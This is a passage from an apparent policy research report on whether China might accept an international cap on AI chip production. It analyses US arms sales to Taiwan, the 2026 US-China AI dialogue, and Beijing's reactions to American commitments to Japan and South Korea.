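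China may have welcomed the excuse to stop arms control talks. It has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long resisted talks that might limit them, so it gave up little by stopping. A State Department spokesman complained that linking arms control to Taiwan raised the risk of an arms race. Beijing answered that the United States bore full responsibility (China Daily, 2024).

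Four months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three weeks earlier, Washington had approved about $2 billion of air-defence missiles and radars for Taiwan, nearly twice the value of the four packages that Beijing had given as its reason for ending the consultations. The larger sale did not stop Beijing from making an agreement about nuclear weapons, but the agreement required little of China, since it had no inspections and did not limit any weapon.

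### The arms package and the summits of 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a record $11.1 billion in arms for Taiwan. China condemned the sale and soon held a two-day military exercise near the island, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also called off discussions about a visit to Beijing by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, according to a Financial Times story cited by Mint, an Indian newspaper. The package was about ten times as large as the four that preceded the halt in 2024, but Beijing's response was not clearly stronger in proportion, and Trump's visit to China remained scheduled.

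Washington had meanwhile put together a second package, worth about $14 billion. It includes Patriot missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles, an air-defence radar and an automated command system, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that from the start of 2026 Chinese officials had asked for smaller packages and slower approvals, with none shortly before or after Trump's visit. In a February phone call Xi urged Trump to treat arms sales with "extreme caution". The administration had planned to notify Congress that month, but delayed doing so after Beijing's criticism.

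When the two leaders met in Beijing in May, Xi warned that their countries could clash over Taiwan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China's Xi warns Trump that differences over Taiwan could lead to conflict* (2026) described the message as harsher than usual. Trump then told Fox News that he was holding the $14 billion package "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip". DW quoted him on whether he would approve it: "I may do it. I may not do it."

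Trump may have set aside one of the Six Assurances by discussing the arms sale with Xi at all. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, points out that Washington told Taipei in 1982 that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales, and that Trump dismissed this as something from long ago (FPRI 2026). Taipei would therefore have good reason to doubt a new assurance if an American president offered one in return for a limit on its chip industry.

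Later in May the Financial Times reported that Beijing would not approve Colby's trip until Washington had decided on the package. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute suspected that Beijing was using military visits as leverage to delay, split up or shrink the sale. But Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst of China, said Beijing knew Trump would not end arms sales and mainly wanted to spare Xi the embarrassment of an announcement before his state visit to Washington in September.

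Less than two weeks before the state visit, Beijing reportedly told Washington that Xi would not come if the United States approved new arms sales before the meeting (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026). The claim comes from unnamed sources. Trump did not approve the sale, so nobody can say whether Beijing would have carried out the threat.

Talks about AI continued in the same weeks. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue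 amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the first meeting by November. Beijing welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Five days after the summit, ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the arms package was still on hold.

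In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the US-China AI dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries agreed on. Nothing he described would limit how many chips either country makes.

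Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety so that AI "always remains under human control". He also told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump answered that he did not support Taiwanese independence. The meeting was friendly even though Washington was tightening its restrictions on AI chips at about that time, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes as a source of new friction.

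Trump still had not approved the package as of early December. Asked about it on 4 December, he said only that "we will make a decision", according to *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定* from Taiwan's UDN. He and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump has said that Xi will come (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Cooper expects no announcement before the summit, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*.

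Wilder's reading looks less convincing than it did in May, because Xi's state visit is over and the arms package is still pending. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) cited analysts who predicted this in September, since the two leaders had two more meetings to come. As long as another summit is coming up, Beijing can turn a short delay into a long one without winning a promise to end the sales. Trump reportedly wants to put off the decision until 2028 or 2029.

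### Did holding back the arms make the AI talks possible?

The sequence of events suggests that Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue in return for US restraint on arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing reportedly made the September summit conditional on no new arms, Trump held back the arms package, which he had described as something to bargain with, and the two governments agreed to the dialogue at the summit. But the reported threat concerned the whole summit, which also dealt with tariffs and Iran. Beijing may have linked Taiwan to its relationship with Trump in general, and agreed to the AI dialogue because the two governments were on good terms and needed something to announce.

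Another possible explanation for the delay is the US war with Iran. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), a Hindustan Times analysis, reports that Washington put the package on hold to make sure it had enough weapons for the war. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also named the Middle East war as one of the things Washington had to consider. A shortage of Patriot missiles is plausible, but it explains late deliveries better than a late approval, because approving a sale does not take missiles out of American stocks and deliveries often follow years later.

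Beijing might also have wanted the AI talks regardless of what happened to the arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese and American officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Xi agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons that November. The United States approved arms sales to Taiwan throughout that year.

The timing is only weak evidence that Beijing made the AI talks depend on the arms delay. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it did. They expect AI talks to advance during an arms hold 80% of the time if the two are linked, and 50% of the time if they are not, since friendly relations tend to produce both AI talks and arms delays. Seeing the talks advance during the hold should then raise their estimate of a link to about 62%. These percentages are invented, but any reasonable ones would leave a lot of doubt.

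A better test will come if Trump approves the package. If Beijing then suspended the AI dialogue while leaving trade alone, that would be strong evidence that it links AI talks to arms sales. If it held a military exercise, refused another Pentagon visit and went on talking about AI, its objection to arms sales would look like less of an obstacle to an agreement on chips. But Beijing gives up almost nothing by talking and would give up a good deal under a chip cap, so it could continue the dialogue after an arms sale and still refuse a cap.

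The long delay also changes what Washington could offer Taipei. In early 2026, Taipei could expect to get the $14 billion package whether or not it accepted a cap, so offering the package would not have given it a reason to accept one. If Taipei now expects to wait until 2029, the offer of approval next year would give it some reason to accept, but Beijing would see that approval as a loss because it would be used to the package being on hold.

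### A deal without weapons

Beijing also objected to the trade agreement that Washington and Taipei reached in January 2026, although the agreement provides no weapons or promise of defence. The Chinese foreign ministry said it firmly opposed any agreement with sovereign or official implications between Taiwan and a country that has diplomatic relations with China. Chinese officials accused Taipei of handing over the island's chip industry to the United States.

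Even if Washington tried to avoid Beijing's objections by paying Taiwan for a chip cap with money and market access, Beijing would protest if the two governments wrote the payments into an official agreement. It would object to the agreement even if it did not care about the money. The model treats such payments, the quantity m, as harmless to China, but Beijing's reaction in January shows that this is too simple.

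China seems to have done little beyond protesting. It did not announce military exercises over the trade deal or cancel Trump's visit, and the AI talks went ahead later in the year. It has also tolerated similar deals before. In 2013, New Zealand and Singapore, which both recognise Beijing, signed trade agreements with Taiwan under the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. Taiwan's president at the time, Ma Ying-jeou, was on good terms with Beijing, whereas Beijing regards the present government as separatist. So wording can help, but Beijing's reaction also depends on who governs in Taipei, and a chip cap would have to outlast several governments there.

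### Suspended talks and refused agreements

When Beijing is angry about Taiwan, it usually suspends talks. It is much harder to find a case in which US support for Taiwan led China to refuse an arms agreement it otherwise wanted. After the F-16 sale of 1992, China stopped attending talks among the five big powers on arms sales to the Middle East, but four months later it signed the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The table lists that treaty and some other agreements that China joined soon after a US move it disliked.

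| American support for Taiwan | What China did within about ten months | What this required of China |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 150 F-16s, September 1992 | Signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | No chemical weapons, and inspections of its chemical industry |
| Two aircraft carrier groups sent towards Taiwan, March 1996 | Signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, September 1996 | No more nuclear tests |
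| $6.4 billion arms sale, January 2010 | Joined a summit pledge on securing nuclear material, April 2010 | Very little |
| About $2 billion arms sale, October 2024 | Agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Very little |
| $11.1 billion arms sale, December 2025, with the next package on hold | Agreed to an AI dialogue, September 2026 | Very little so far |

The nuclear test ban is the most useful comparison for a chip cap. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only about 45, so the treaty would freeze a large American lead in knowledge, just as a cap could freeze an American lead in computing power. Beijing signed six months after American carriers had sailed towards Taiwan during a crisis. China has never ratified the treaty, but neither has the United States, and China has not announced a test since signing. Most of the world was also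 pressing China to sign, and it might not face the same pressure over chips.

Beijing has blocked practical cooperation in disputes over recognition of Taiwan. In January 1997 it used its UN Security Council veto to stop a military observer mission to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taipei and had invited Taiwanese officials to the signing of its peace accords. It let the mission go ahead ten days later, after talks with the Guatemalans. In 1999 it vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia, which had just recognised Taipei. Chinese diplomats said the force was no longer needed, but few other governments believed them. Neither mission mattered much to China, so it gave up little by vetoing them. But MIRI's draft agreement would also give China a veto over the body in charge of a chip cap, and China might use that veto in the same way if Taiwan's role looked too much like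 that of a state.

There may also be refusals that nobody knows about, because Beijing can let a proposal lapse without explaining why. In every case in the table, American support for Taiwan was separate from the agreement that China joined, so Beijing could protest against the F-16s and still sign the chemical weapons treaty. If Washington openly gave Taiwan a defence guarantee in exchange for its consent to a chip cap, Beijing could not separate the two so easily, because Chinese leaders would have to explain at home why they had joined an agreement that gave Taiwan American protection.

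## How Beijing has responded to US alliances with Japan and South Korea

Beijing would not open full relations with Washington until the Americans agreed to end their defence treaty with Taiwan, but it did not make the same demand over Japan. In July 1972 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told a visiting Japanese politician, Takeiri Yoshikatsu, that China would not ask Tokyo to give up its security treaty with the United States, according to *The Top Secret Document that Took Tanaka Kakuei to Beijing*. Minutes in the Japanese foreign ministry's *Japan-China Diplomatic Normalization Negotiations Record* (1972) indicate that when Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei came to Beijing that September, Zhou preferred not to discuss the treaty and left Tokyo to handle its own relations with Washington. China and Japan opened diplomatic relations a few days later, with tens of thousands of American troops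 still in Japan.

Since then, China has mostly tolerated the American alliances with Japan and South Korea. But it punished South Korea in 2016 and 2017 for accepting an American missile-defence battery, and it has been punishing Japan since November 2025 for a remark about Taiwan.

### What Kissinger and Nixon told Zhou

Zhou had been much more critical of the American alliance with Japan a year earlier. On his first visit to Beijing, in July 1971, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told Zhou that American forces in Japan were "totally insignificant" beside the power Japan could build for itself, according to a record quoted by Shaffer. They discussed the subject again in October, as recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, Beijing, October 22, 1971* (1971). Zhou expected Japan's economic expansion to lead to military expansion, and he wanted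 Japan to become neutral.

Kissinger replied that neutral countries that protect themselves, such as Switzerland and Sweden, keep large forces for their size. He argued that a neutral Japan would do the same and that its industry would make it a danger to all its neighbours, so the American treaty was "actually a restraint on Japan". He said the United States would withdraw if Tokyo ever asked, but that China would come to regret the withdrawal.

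Zhou asked whether American nuclear protection might embolden Japan to threaten others. Kissinger said the protection applied mainly to a nuclear attack on the Japanese islands, and he doubted that it would cover a war caused by Japanese expansion. He added that without this protection, Japan could quickly make its own nuclear bombs from the plutonium in its civilian programme. Zhou replied, "You have your view and we have ours," and proposed to wait and see.

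Kissinger also told Zhou that the United States would oppose Japanese nuclear weapons, favour limiting Japan's conventional forces to what it needed to defend its four main islands, and oppose any Japanese military presence in Taiwan or Korea. Zhou especially wanted assurance that Japanese troops would not replace American ones in South Korea, and Kissinger gave it. He added that the American treaty with Seoul did not cover an attack by South Korea on its neighbours.

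Nixon made the same case in person in February 1972. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972), he promised to discourage Japan from moving into Taiwan as American forces left. He warned that if the United States left Japan "naked", the Japanese might build up their own forces or turn to the Soviet Union. Zhou did not respond to this until the next day, after Nixon had admitted that he could not guarantee Japan's behaviour and could only influence it through a close relationship. Zhou predicted that at a certain point the Japanese would "cease listening to your words", according to the American record of that second conversation.

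The Japanese government used the same argument. According to an American note of their meeting before Kissinger's October trip, Japan's ambassador asked him to emphasise the treaty's importance if Japan came up in Beijing, and called the treaty a big element in China's own security. After the trip, Kissinger told the ambassador that he had made a strong pitch for the alliance.

Zhou never told the Americans that he accepted the argument about restraint. He may have dropped his objection to the treaty because China was worried about the Soviet Union, which Nixon said had more forces on the Chinese border than facing NATO. The Americans kept the alliance but offered Zhou reassurance by telling him what they would not let Japan do. A similar promise might make Beijing more willing to accept a guarantee offered to Tokyo in return for a chip cap, although China no longer needs American help against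 Moscow.

### Why China became less tolerant

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the US-Japan alliance took on new tasks. In 1997 Washington and Tokyo agreed that Japan would support American forces in "situations in areas surrounding Japan", but did not say whether that included Taiwan. They also began joint research on missile defence.

The political scientist Thomas Christensen, in *China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma In East Asia* (1999), described Beijing as deeply sensitive to almost any change in the alliance, including a larger Japanese share of the work and the missile-defence research. Tokyo had less reason to arm when American forces defended Japan. If Washington asked Japan to do more, the alliance would encourage the rearmament Zhou had feared instead of restraining it.

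Christensen also explained why defensive weapons could alarm China. Beijing relies partly on the threat of its missiles to deter Taiwan from declaring independence. Ships that defend Japan against missiles could sail towards Taiwan and weaken that threat. Jervis's rule that defensive measures cause less alarm therefore works poorly for weapons that could help protect Taiwan.

Lind disputed Christensen's conclusion and argued that Washington need not limit Japan's role out of fear of a regional conflict. Christensen's *Fostering Stability or Creating a Monster?* (2006) later found that fairly assertive American policies had apparently led China to reassure its neighbours, because it feared encirclement. If so, a stronger alliance might sometimes make Beijing more accommodating. But China can reassure its neighbours without accepting any limit on its industry, so this is only weak evidence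 that pressure would help persuade it to join a cap.

Beijing has often done little more than protest. In April 2014 President Obama said in Tokyo that America's treaty commitment to defend Japan covered the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. China's foreign ministry objected, but seven months later Xi met Japan's prime minister in Beijing and announced a climate agreement with Obama. In 2021 President Biden and Japan's prime minister mentioned Taiwan in a joint statement, the first by the two countries' leaders to do so since 1969. Beijing again protested but imposed no trade sanctions.

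### Japan's remark about Taiwan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Japanese law allows Japan to use force in such a situation to support an ally under attack, even if nobody has attacked Japan itself. No sitting prime minister had publicly described a case this specific before, according to *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, Japan Times, 2026).

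Beijing demanded that Japan's prime minister retract her remark about Taiwan. The table lists Beijing's main measures, with dates from Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*.

| Date | Chinese measure | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Warned its citizens against visiting Japan | Visits from mainland China fell by about 45% in December from a year earlier, and airlines later cut flights |
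| 19 November 2025 | Told Japan its seafood procedures were inadequate, in effect renewing a ban | Limited new losses, because China had only partly lifted an earlier ban |
| 6 January 2026 | Banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users or for purposes that would strengthen Japan's military | Disrupted civilian supplies too |
| 24 February 2026 | Banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and tightened checks on another 20 | No gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium reached Japan in June, though this was not due to the February step alone |

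Japan also accused Chinese fighters of aiming targeting radar at its military aircraft twice near Okinawa on 6 December, which Beijing disputes.

The clearest trade figure is for yttrium oxide, which toolmakers use to coat the inside of chip-etching machines. Johnson and Yoshida report that Chinese exports to Japan fell 98%, from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. The dispute may not explain the whole drop, because China had required licences for yttrium exports to every country since April 2025. Even so, Beijing can put pressure on a part of Japan's chip industry that a cap would need to regulate.

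China gave up very little in sales by withholding the material. Yttrium oxide cost less than $10 a kilogram at the start of 2025, so 887 tonnes would have been worth under $9 million. Japanese manufacturers could lose much more, because the lack of a small ingredient can stop production of an expensive machine. Because China lost so little, the embargo is poor evidence by Fearon's standard that Beijing minds the remark a great deal. The length of the dispute is better evidence, since a year of bad relations with a major trading partner also hurts Chinese companies.

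Japanese firms have not left China in large numbers. In an October 2026 survey by PwC Japan, 49% of respondents planned to keep their existing operations there, up from 39% a year earlier. The share considering moving production or purchasing elsewhere fell from 26% to 23%. This might give Beijing confidence that it can keep pressuring Japan without losing Japanese investment.

Takaichi said in January that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed over Taiwan, but warned that abandoning American forces could undermine the alliance. She has not retracted her original remark. When she attended the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi shook her hand but held no formal talks with her. She said there that Japan's position on Taiwan was unchanged. Global Times' *Takaichi claims to stick to bilateral diplomatic document with China* (2026) dismissed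 this as falling short of a retraction.

The next day China's foreign ministry again told Japan to "correct its wrong words", according to The Straits Times' *China says Japan must change 'attitude', after Xi snub of Takaichi*. Beijing has suspended some of its broader export controls until 10 January 2027 under a truce with Washington, but the restrictions aimed at Japan remain.

In November 2025, Beijing was punishing Japan for describing what it might do for Taiwan and the United States. Washington had not given Japan a new guarantee at the time. A chip deal that gave Japan more American protection might therefore provoke Beijing less than one that gave Japan a larger part in defending Taiwan, even if the second deal included no new promise to Japan.

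### A radar in South Korea

In July 2016 Washington and Seoul announced that they would deploy THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that shoots down shorter-range missiles as they descend. North Korea had tested a nuclear device in January and launched a long-range rocket in February. The two governments said the system was meant only to defend against North Korea.

Beijing objected mainly to THAAD's radar. The system's interceptors could not stop Chinese missiles bound for the United States, because the missiles would fly too high and mostly too far north. But China then had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the American mainland, and it feared that the radar would track them early in flight and pass the data to defences elsewhere. Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms control specialist, argued that a radar in South Korea could observe Chinese warheads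 from behind and help the Americans tell them from decoys. Fewer warheads might then get through, which would weaken China's ability to deter a nuclear attack.

The Americans said they would run the THAAD radar in a shorter-range mode designed to guide the system's interceptors. South Korea's defence ministry put the range in that mode at 600 to 800 kilometres, enough to cover only the nearest parts of China. The radar's other mode had a range of roughly 2,000 kilometres, and Beijing did not trust the Americans not to use it. This was a security dilemma in Jervis's sense, because China could not verify from outside how the Americans would use a system they called defensive.

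China never formally announced sanctions. But after Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, gave up a golf course for the THAAD site, Chinese inspectors began closing its supermarkets for alleged safety violations. By spring 2017, 87 of its 99 large stores in China had shut. In March 2017, Chinese authorities told travel agencies to stop selling group tours to South Korea, and visits by Chinese travelers fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017.

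The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated in May 2017 that the THAAD dispute could cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year, about 0.5% of its economy. It put China's loss at 1.1 trillion won (roughly $1 billion), or about 0.01% of its economy. If the estimate is right, Beijing was willing to lose at least that much in the hope of stopping THAAD or discouraging something similar. That loss is a very low minimum for the harm Beijing saw in the system.

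South Korean exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, helped by strong sales of memory chips. Chinese factories needed those chips and could not easily buy enough elsewhere. South Korea's memory industry, which would give Seoul leverage over a chip cap, thus also seems to have protected part of the country's trade from Chinese retaliation. That protection will weaken if Chinese memory makers catch up.

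Moon Jae-in, elected president of South Korea in May 2017, wanted to repair relations with China. On 30 October his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that Seoul was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American-led missile-defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These became known as the "three noes". The next day China and South Korea announced that they would return relations to normal.

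Beijing had wanted the existing THAAD battery removed, but it accepted limits on future steps instead, and the battery stayed. Japan similarly accepted existing American bases in 1922 in return for a freeze on new fortifications. South Korea also gave up little by restricting itself, because it had no firm plans to do any of the three things.

The settlement left each side's obligations unclear. Beijing let group tours resume only gradually and fully lifted the ban in August 2023, while South Korean performers and television programmes faced informal restrictions for years. In 2022 China claimed that Seoul had also agreed to restrict the existing battery's operation. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government denied this and said the three noes had never been a binding promise. A reassurance in a chip agreement would need to state more clearly what each side had promised and whether those promises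 bound later governments.

### Nuclear consultation and submarines

In January 2023, Yoon said that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. In the Washington Declaration that April, he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Biden offered him a larger say in planning for nuclear war. The two governments created a Nuclear Consultative Group, and an American submarine that carries nuclear missiles visited Busan in July.

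China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using the Korean problem to create tension. It also summoned a South Korean diplomat in Beijing to complain about the same summit's joint statement, which mentioned Taiwan. Beijing did not close shops or stop tours. In August it restored group tours to South Korea, but it did the same for dozens of other countries, so this was probably not a reward for Seoul.

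The Washington Declaration gave Beijing less to fear than THAAD had. An American submarine can hit China from almost anywhere in the Pacific, so a visit to Busan did not extend its reach. Through the Nuclear Consultative Group, South Korea gained a say in planning but no control over the weapons, much as West Germany did in 1966. The declaration also made a South Korean bomb less likely, which China wanted too. A similar offer in return for a chip cap would probably do Beijing little harm, but it might not be worth much to Seoul now that the group already exists.

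South Korea's planned nuclear-powered submarines are harder to explain. When President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in October 2025, he asked for fuel for them and said diesel submarines had trouble tracking North Korean and Chinese submarines. His office later said he meant directions at sea, not any country's vessels. Trump announced his approval the next day, and the head of the US Navy said in November that he would naturally expect the submarines to help counter China.

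Beijing's first response to the South Korean submarine plan was mild, although a submarine that can stay underwater for months and follow Chinese ones is a more obvious threat to Chinese forces than a meeting about nuclear plans. A foreign ministry spokesman said China hoped that South Korea and the United States would meet their non-proliferation obligations. Xi met Lee in South Korea two days after Trump's announcement, and Lee made a state visit to Beijing in January 2026. China also suspended sanctions on the South Korean-owned shipyard in Philadelphia where Trump had said the submarines would be built, though it did so as part of its trade truce with Washington.

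Beijing may have shown restraint so far partly because the submarines are still years from completion. *North Korea denounces Seoul's nuclear submarine program, warns of 'unparalleled power'* (Mahmud, 2026) reports that Seoul unveiled the programme in May 2026, hopes to launch the first submarine by the mid-2030s and wants it in service by the end of that decade. Seoul has since approved construction of the submarines, which will have nuclear engines but conventional weapons and are meant to deter North Korea (CNN Chile, *Corea del Sur aprueba construcción de submarinos de propulsión nuclear*, 2026). Beijing still has years to press Seoul to limit or cancel the programme, so its early restraint does not show that it will accept the finished submarines.

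North Korea has protested much more strongly. Its foreign ministry called the US approval of South Korea's nuclear submarine "a dangerous development", according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says US approval for South Korea's nuclear submarine increases regional instability* (2026), and in August it had threatened to build forces that could neutralise the new threat. A security inducement could be worth less to Seoul than it first appears, even if China tolerates it, because North Korea might respond by building more weapons.

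### Comparing the responses

The table compares the main episodes and adds the deployment to Japan of Typhon, a mobile American missile launcher. American forces brought it to Iwakuni for an exercise in September 2025 and removed it in November. Typhon can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which could reach the Chinese mainland from Iwakuni.

| Episode | Type of commitment | Link to Taiwan | Reach against Chinese forces | Chinese response | Duration |
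|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan treaty, 1972 | Existing pledge and bases | Bases could support a war over Taiwan | Already present | Set the treaty aside and opened relations | No dispute at the time |
| Senkaku pledge, 2014 | Restated promise to Japan | None stated | No new reach | Protest | Leaders met after seven months |
| THAAD, 2016–17 | American missile defence | None stated | Radar might track Chinese missiles | Pressure on shops, tourism and entertainment | Nearly 16 months to a settlement, with some curbs for years |
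| Washington Declaration, 2023 | Nuclear consultation | Mentioned in a separate joint statement | No important new reach | Protest | No lasting sanctions |
| Typhon in Japan, 2025 | Temporary American deployment | Possible use in a Taiwan war | Could hit the mainland | Protest | About two months |
| South Korean submarines, from 2025 | Approval and technical help | Possible future use | Could track Chinese submarines | Mild warning at first | Still years from service |
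| Takaichi's remark, from 2025 | Possible Japanese military role | Direct | No new reach | Travel warning and trade restrictions | Unresolved after a year |

These cases give some support to the idea that Beijing tolerates pledges against North Korea and alternatives to national nuclear weapons, but punishes US allies for roles in defending Taiwan and for systems that weaken China's nuclear deterrent. The Washington Declaration fits the first half, and THAAD and Takaichi's remark fit the second. THAAD also shows that calling a system a defence against North Korea does not make it acceptable to Beijing if Beijing thinks the system can be used against China.

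Other cases fit less well, because China does not always punish the deployment of weapons that threaten it. The United States already had two radars of the same type as THAAD's in Japan, one since 2006 and the other since 2014, and China had not imposed comparable sanctions over them. The Typhon launcher could strike Chinese bases directly, but China only protested. China did punish Japan heavily over Takaichi's remark, even though the remark added no weapons.

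Beijing's decision to punish an ally may depend partly on whether it expects that ally to give way. In 2016 South Korea had a divided public and a large tourist trade with China, and its president had attended a military parade in Beijing the year before. Chinese leaders could reasonably hope to change its policy, whereas Japan was less likely to remove the radars. If this is right, the sanctions reflected both how vulnerable Seoul looked and how much harm Beijing saw in THAAD.

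Timing also affects how Beijing responds. China was far weaker in 1972 than it is now. In late 2025 it had reason to stay friendly with Lee while it quarrelled with Takaichi, a nationalist it already distrusted over Japan's wartime history. It responded mildly to the submarines, but might have been harsher a year earlier or under a different South Korean president. The cases are too few and too different to separate the effect of the commitment from the effect of the politics around it.

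In both major disputes, Beijing directed its economic pressure at the ally while continuing to cooperate with Washington. THAAD was an American system, but two months after the decision to deploy it in South Korea, Xi and Obama jointly announced that their countries had joined the Paris climate agreement. During the dispute with Japan, Xi met Trump repeatedly and agreed to the AI dialogue. This is mildly encouraging for a cap, but neither deal required China to approve what the ally had done, just as the agreements it joined after American arms sales to Taiwan did not require it to approve those sales.

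Because Beijing focuses on the ally, it could also punish a producer for accepting American protection. In the bargaining model's worked example, if Chinese retaliation cut the value of each unit of guarantee from 2 to 1.5, the producer would need a little over five units instead of four. Washington could avoid this if Beijing agreed to the guarantee before it was announced, or promised as part of the cap not to punish the producer.

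US commitments to Japan and South Korea seem to provoke China less than similar commitments to Taiwan, but the difference is clearer for South Korea. A promise to defend South Korea against North Korea can leave Taiwan out entirely. Separating Japan's defence from Taiwan is harder, because the 1960 treaty lets American forces use Japanese bases to maintain security in the wider Far East, and the bases on Okinawa are close to Taiwan. Japan's westernmost island is about 120 kilometres from Taiwan, and Tokyo regards a Chinese takeover of Taiwan as a threat to Japan's existence, as Johnson and Yoshida report. The guarantee Japan would value most in return for a chip cap may therefore be one that involves Taiwan.

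## What Chinese officials, experts and the public say

None of Beijing's main public texts on AI makes cooperation conditional on Taiwan or American alliances. None accepts a limit on computing power either, and several call for more. These texts are weaker evidence than China's past conduct, but they indicate which positions Beijing would have to change or explain away to join a chip cap.

### Alliances in the 2025 white paper

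Beijing set out its current view of alliances in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), a white paper released three weeks after Takaichi's remark about Taiwan. It was China's first white paper on arms control since 2005. Rust (2025) warned in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that it might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's nuclear arsenal and strategy.

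In the white paper, Beijing accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of strengthening alliances in the Asia-Pacific, exercising extended deterrence and placing intermediate-range missiles in the region. It also "firmly opposes nuclear sharing, extended deterrence" and similar arrangements. This wording exaggerates what Beijing insists on in practice. Taken literally, it rejects the US protection that Japan and South Korea have had for decades, but Beijing opened relations with both countries while they had it, and protested only when Washington gave Seoul a larger say in nuclear planning.

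Beijing is slightly more selective in opposing missile defence. It objects to systems that undermine the "legitimate security interests" of other countries, so it might accept a short-range battery that protects a single city. But Beijing would judge for itself which systems undermine those interests, and it promises to "resolutely counter" anything that threatens its core interests.

The white paper never mentions Taiwan, but it uses the phrase "core interests", Beijing's usual term for the island. It may also allude to Taiwan when it says China sells weapons only to sovereign states and never to "entities with no governmental authorization". That wording matches Beijing's complaint about American arms sales to Taipei.

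Beijing has changed the passage on Korea since 2005, when it still endorsed a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons. It now leaves out that goal and asks "relevant parties" to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion". Beijing may therefore have less sympathy than before for the argument that South Korea needs more protection from the North.

### Who should cut first

The white paper's passages on nuclear disarmament may be more relevant to a chip cap than its complaints about alliances. Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first, with the other nuclear powers joining negotiations "when conditions are ripe". If it applied the same rule to chips, it would expect large American cuts before it accepted any ceiling of its own, and a cap on new production alone would fall well short of that.

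The closest nuclear equivalent to a chip cap is a proposed ban on making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Like a chip cap, it would stop production of a key ingredient without removing existing stocks. China supports negotiating such a ban, but only in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus and has failed for decades to agree on one. The other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty say they have stopped producing fissile material for weapons. China has never declared that it has, so its support for a ban has barely constrained it.

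China's record on chemical weapons inspections is more encouraging. According to China's State Council Information Office, international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites by the end of 2024, more than in any other country, and 508 of those were to civilian industrial plants. Beijing will evidently let foreigners into commercial factories under a treaty whose rules apply to everyone, and a chip cap would need similar access. On nuclear weapons, however, Beijing holds that each country should decide how much to disclose. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that the white paper does not commit Beijing to restricting any particular weapons system.

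### Rules for AI, but more computing power

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for international rules on AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing backed risk assessment and human control, but opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It took much the same position in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan includes safety testing and stricter rules for riskier systems. It also calls for faster construction of data centres and computing capacity, and for helping poorer countries use AI. It recommends low-power chips to save energy, but sets no limit on chip production.

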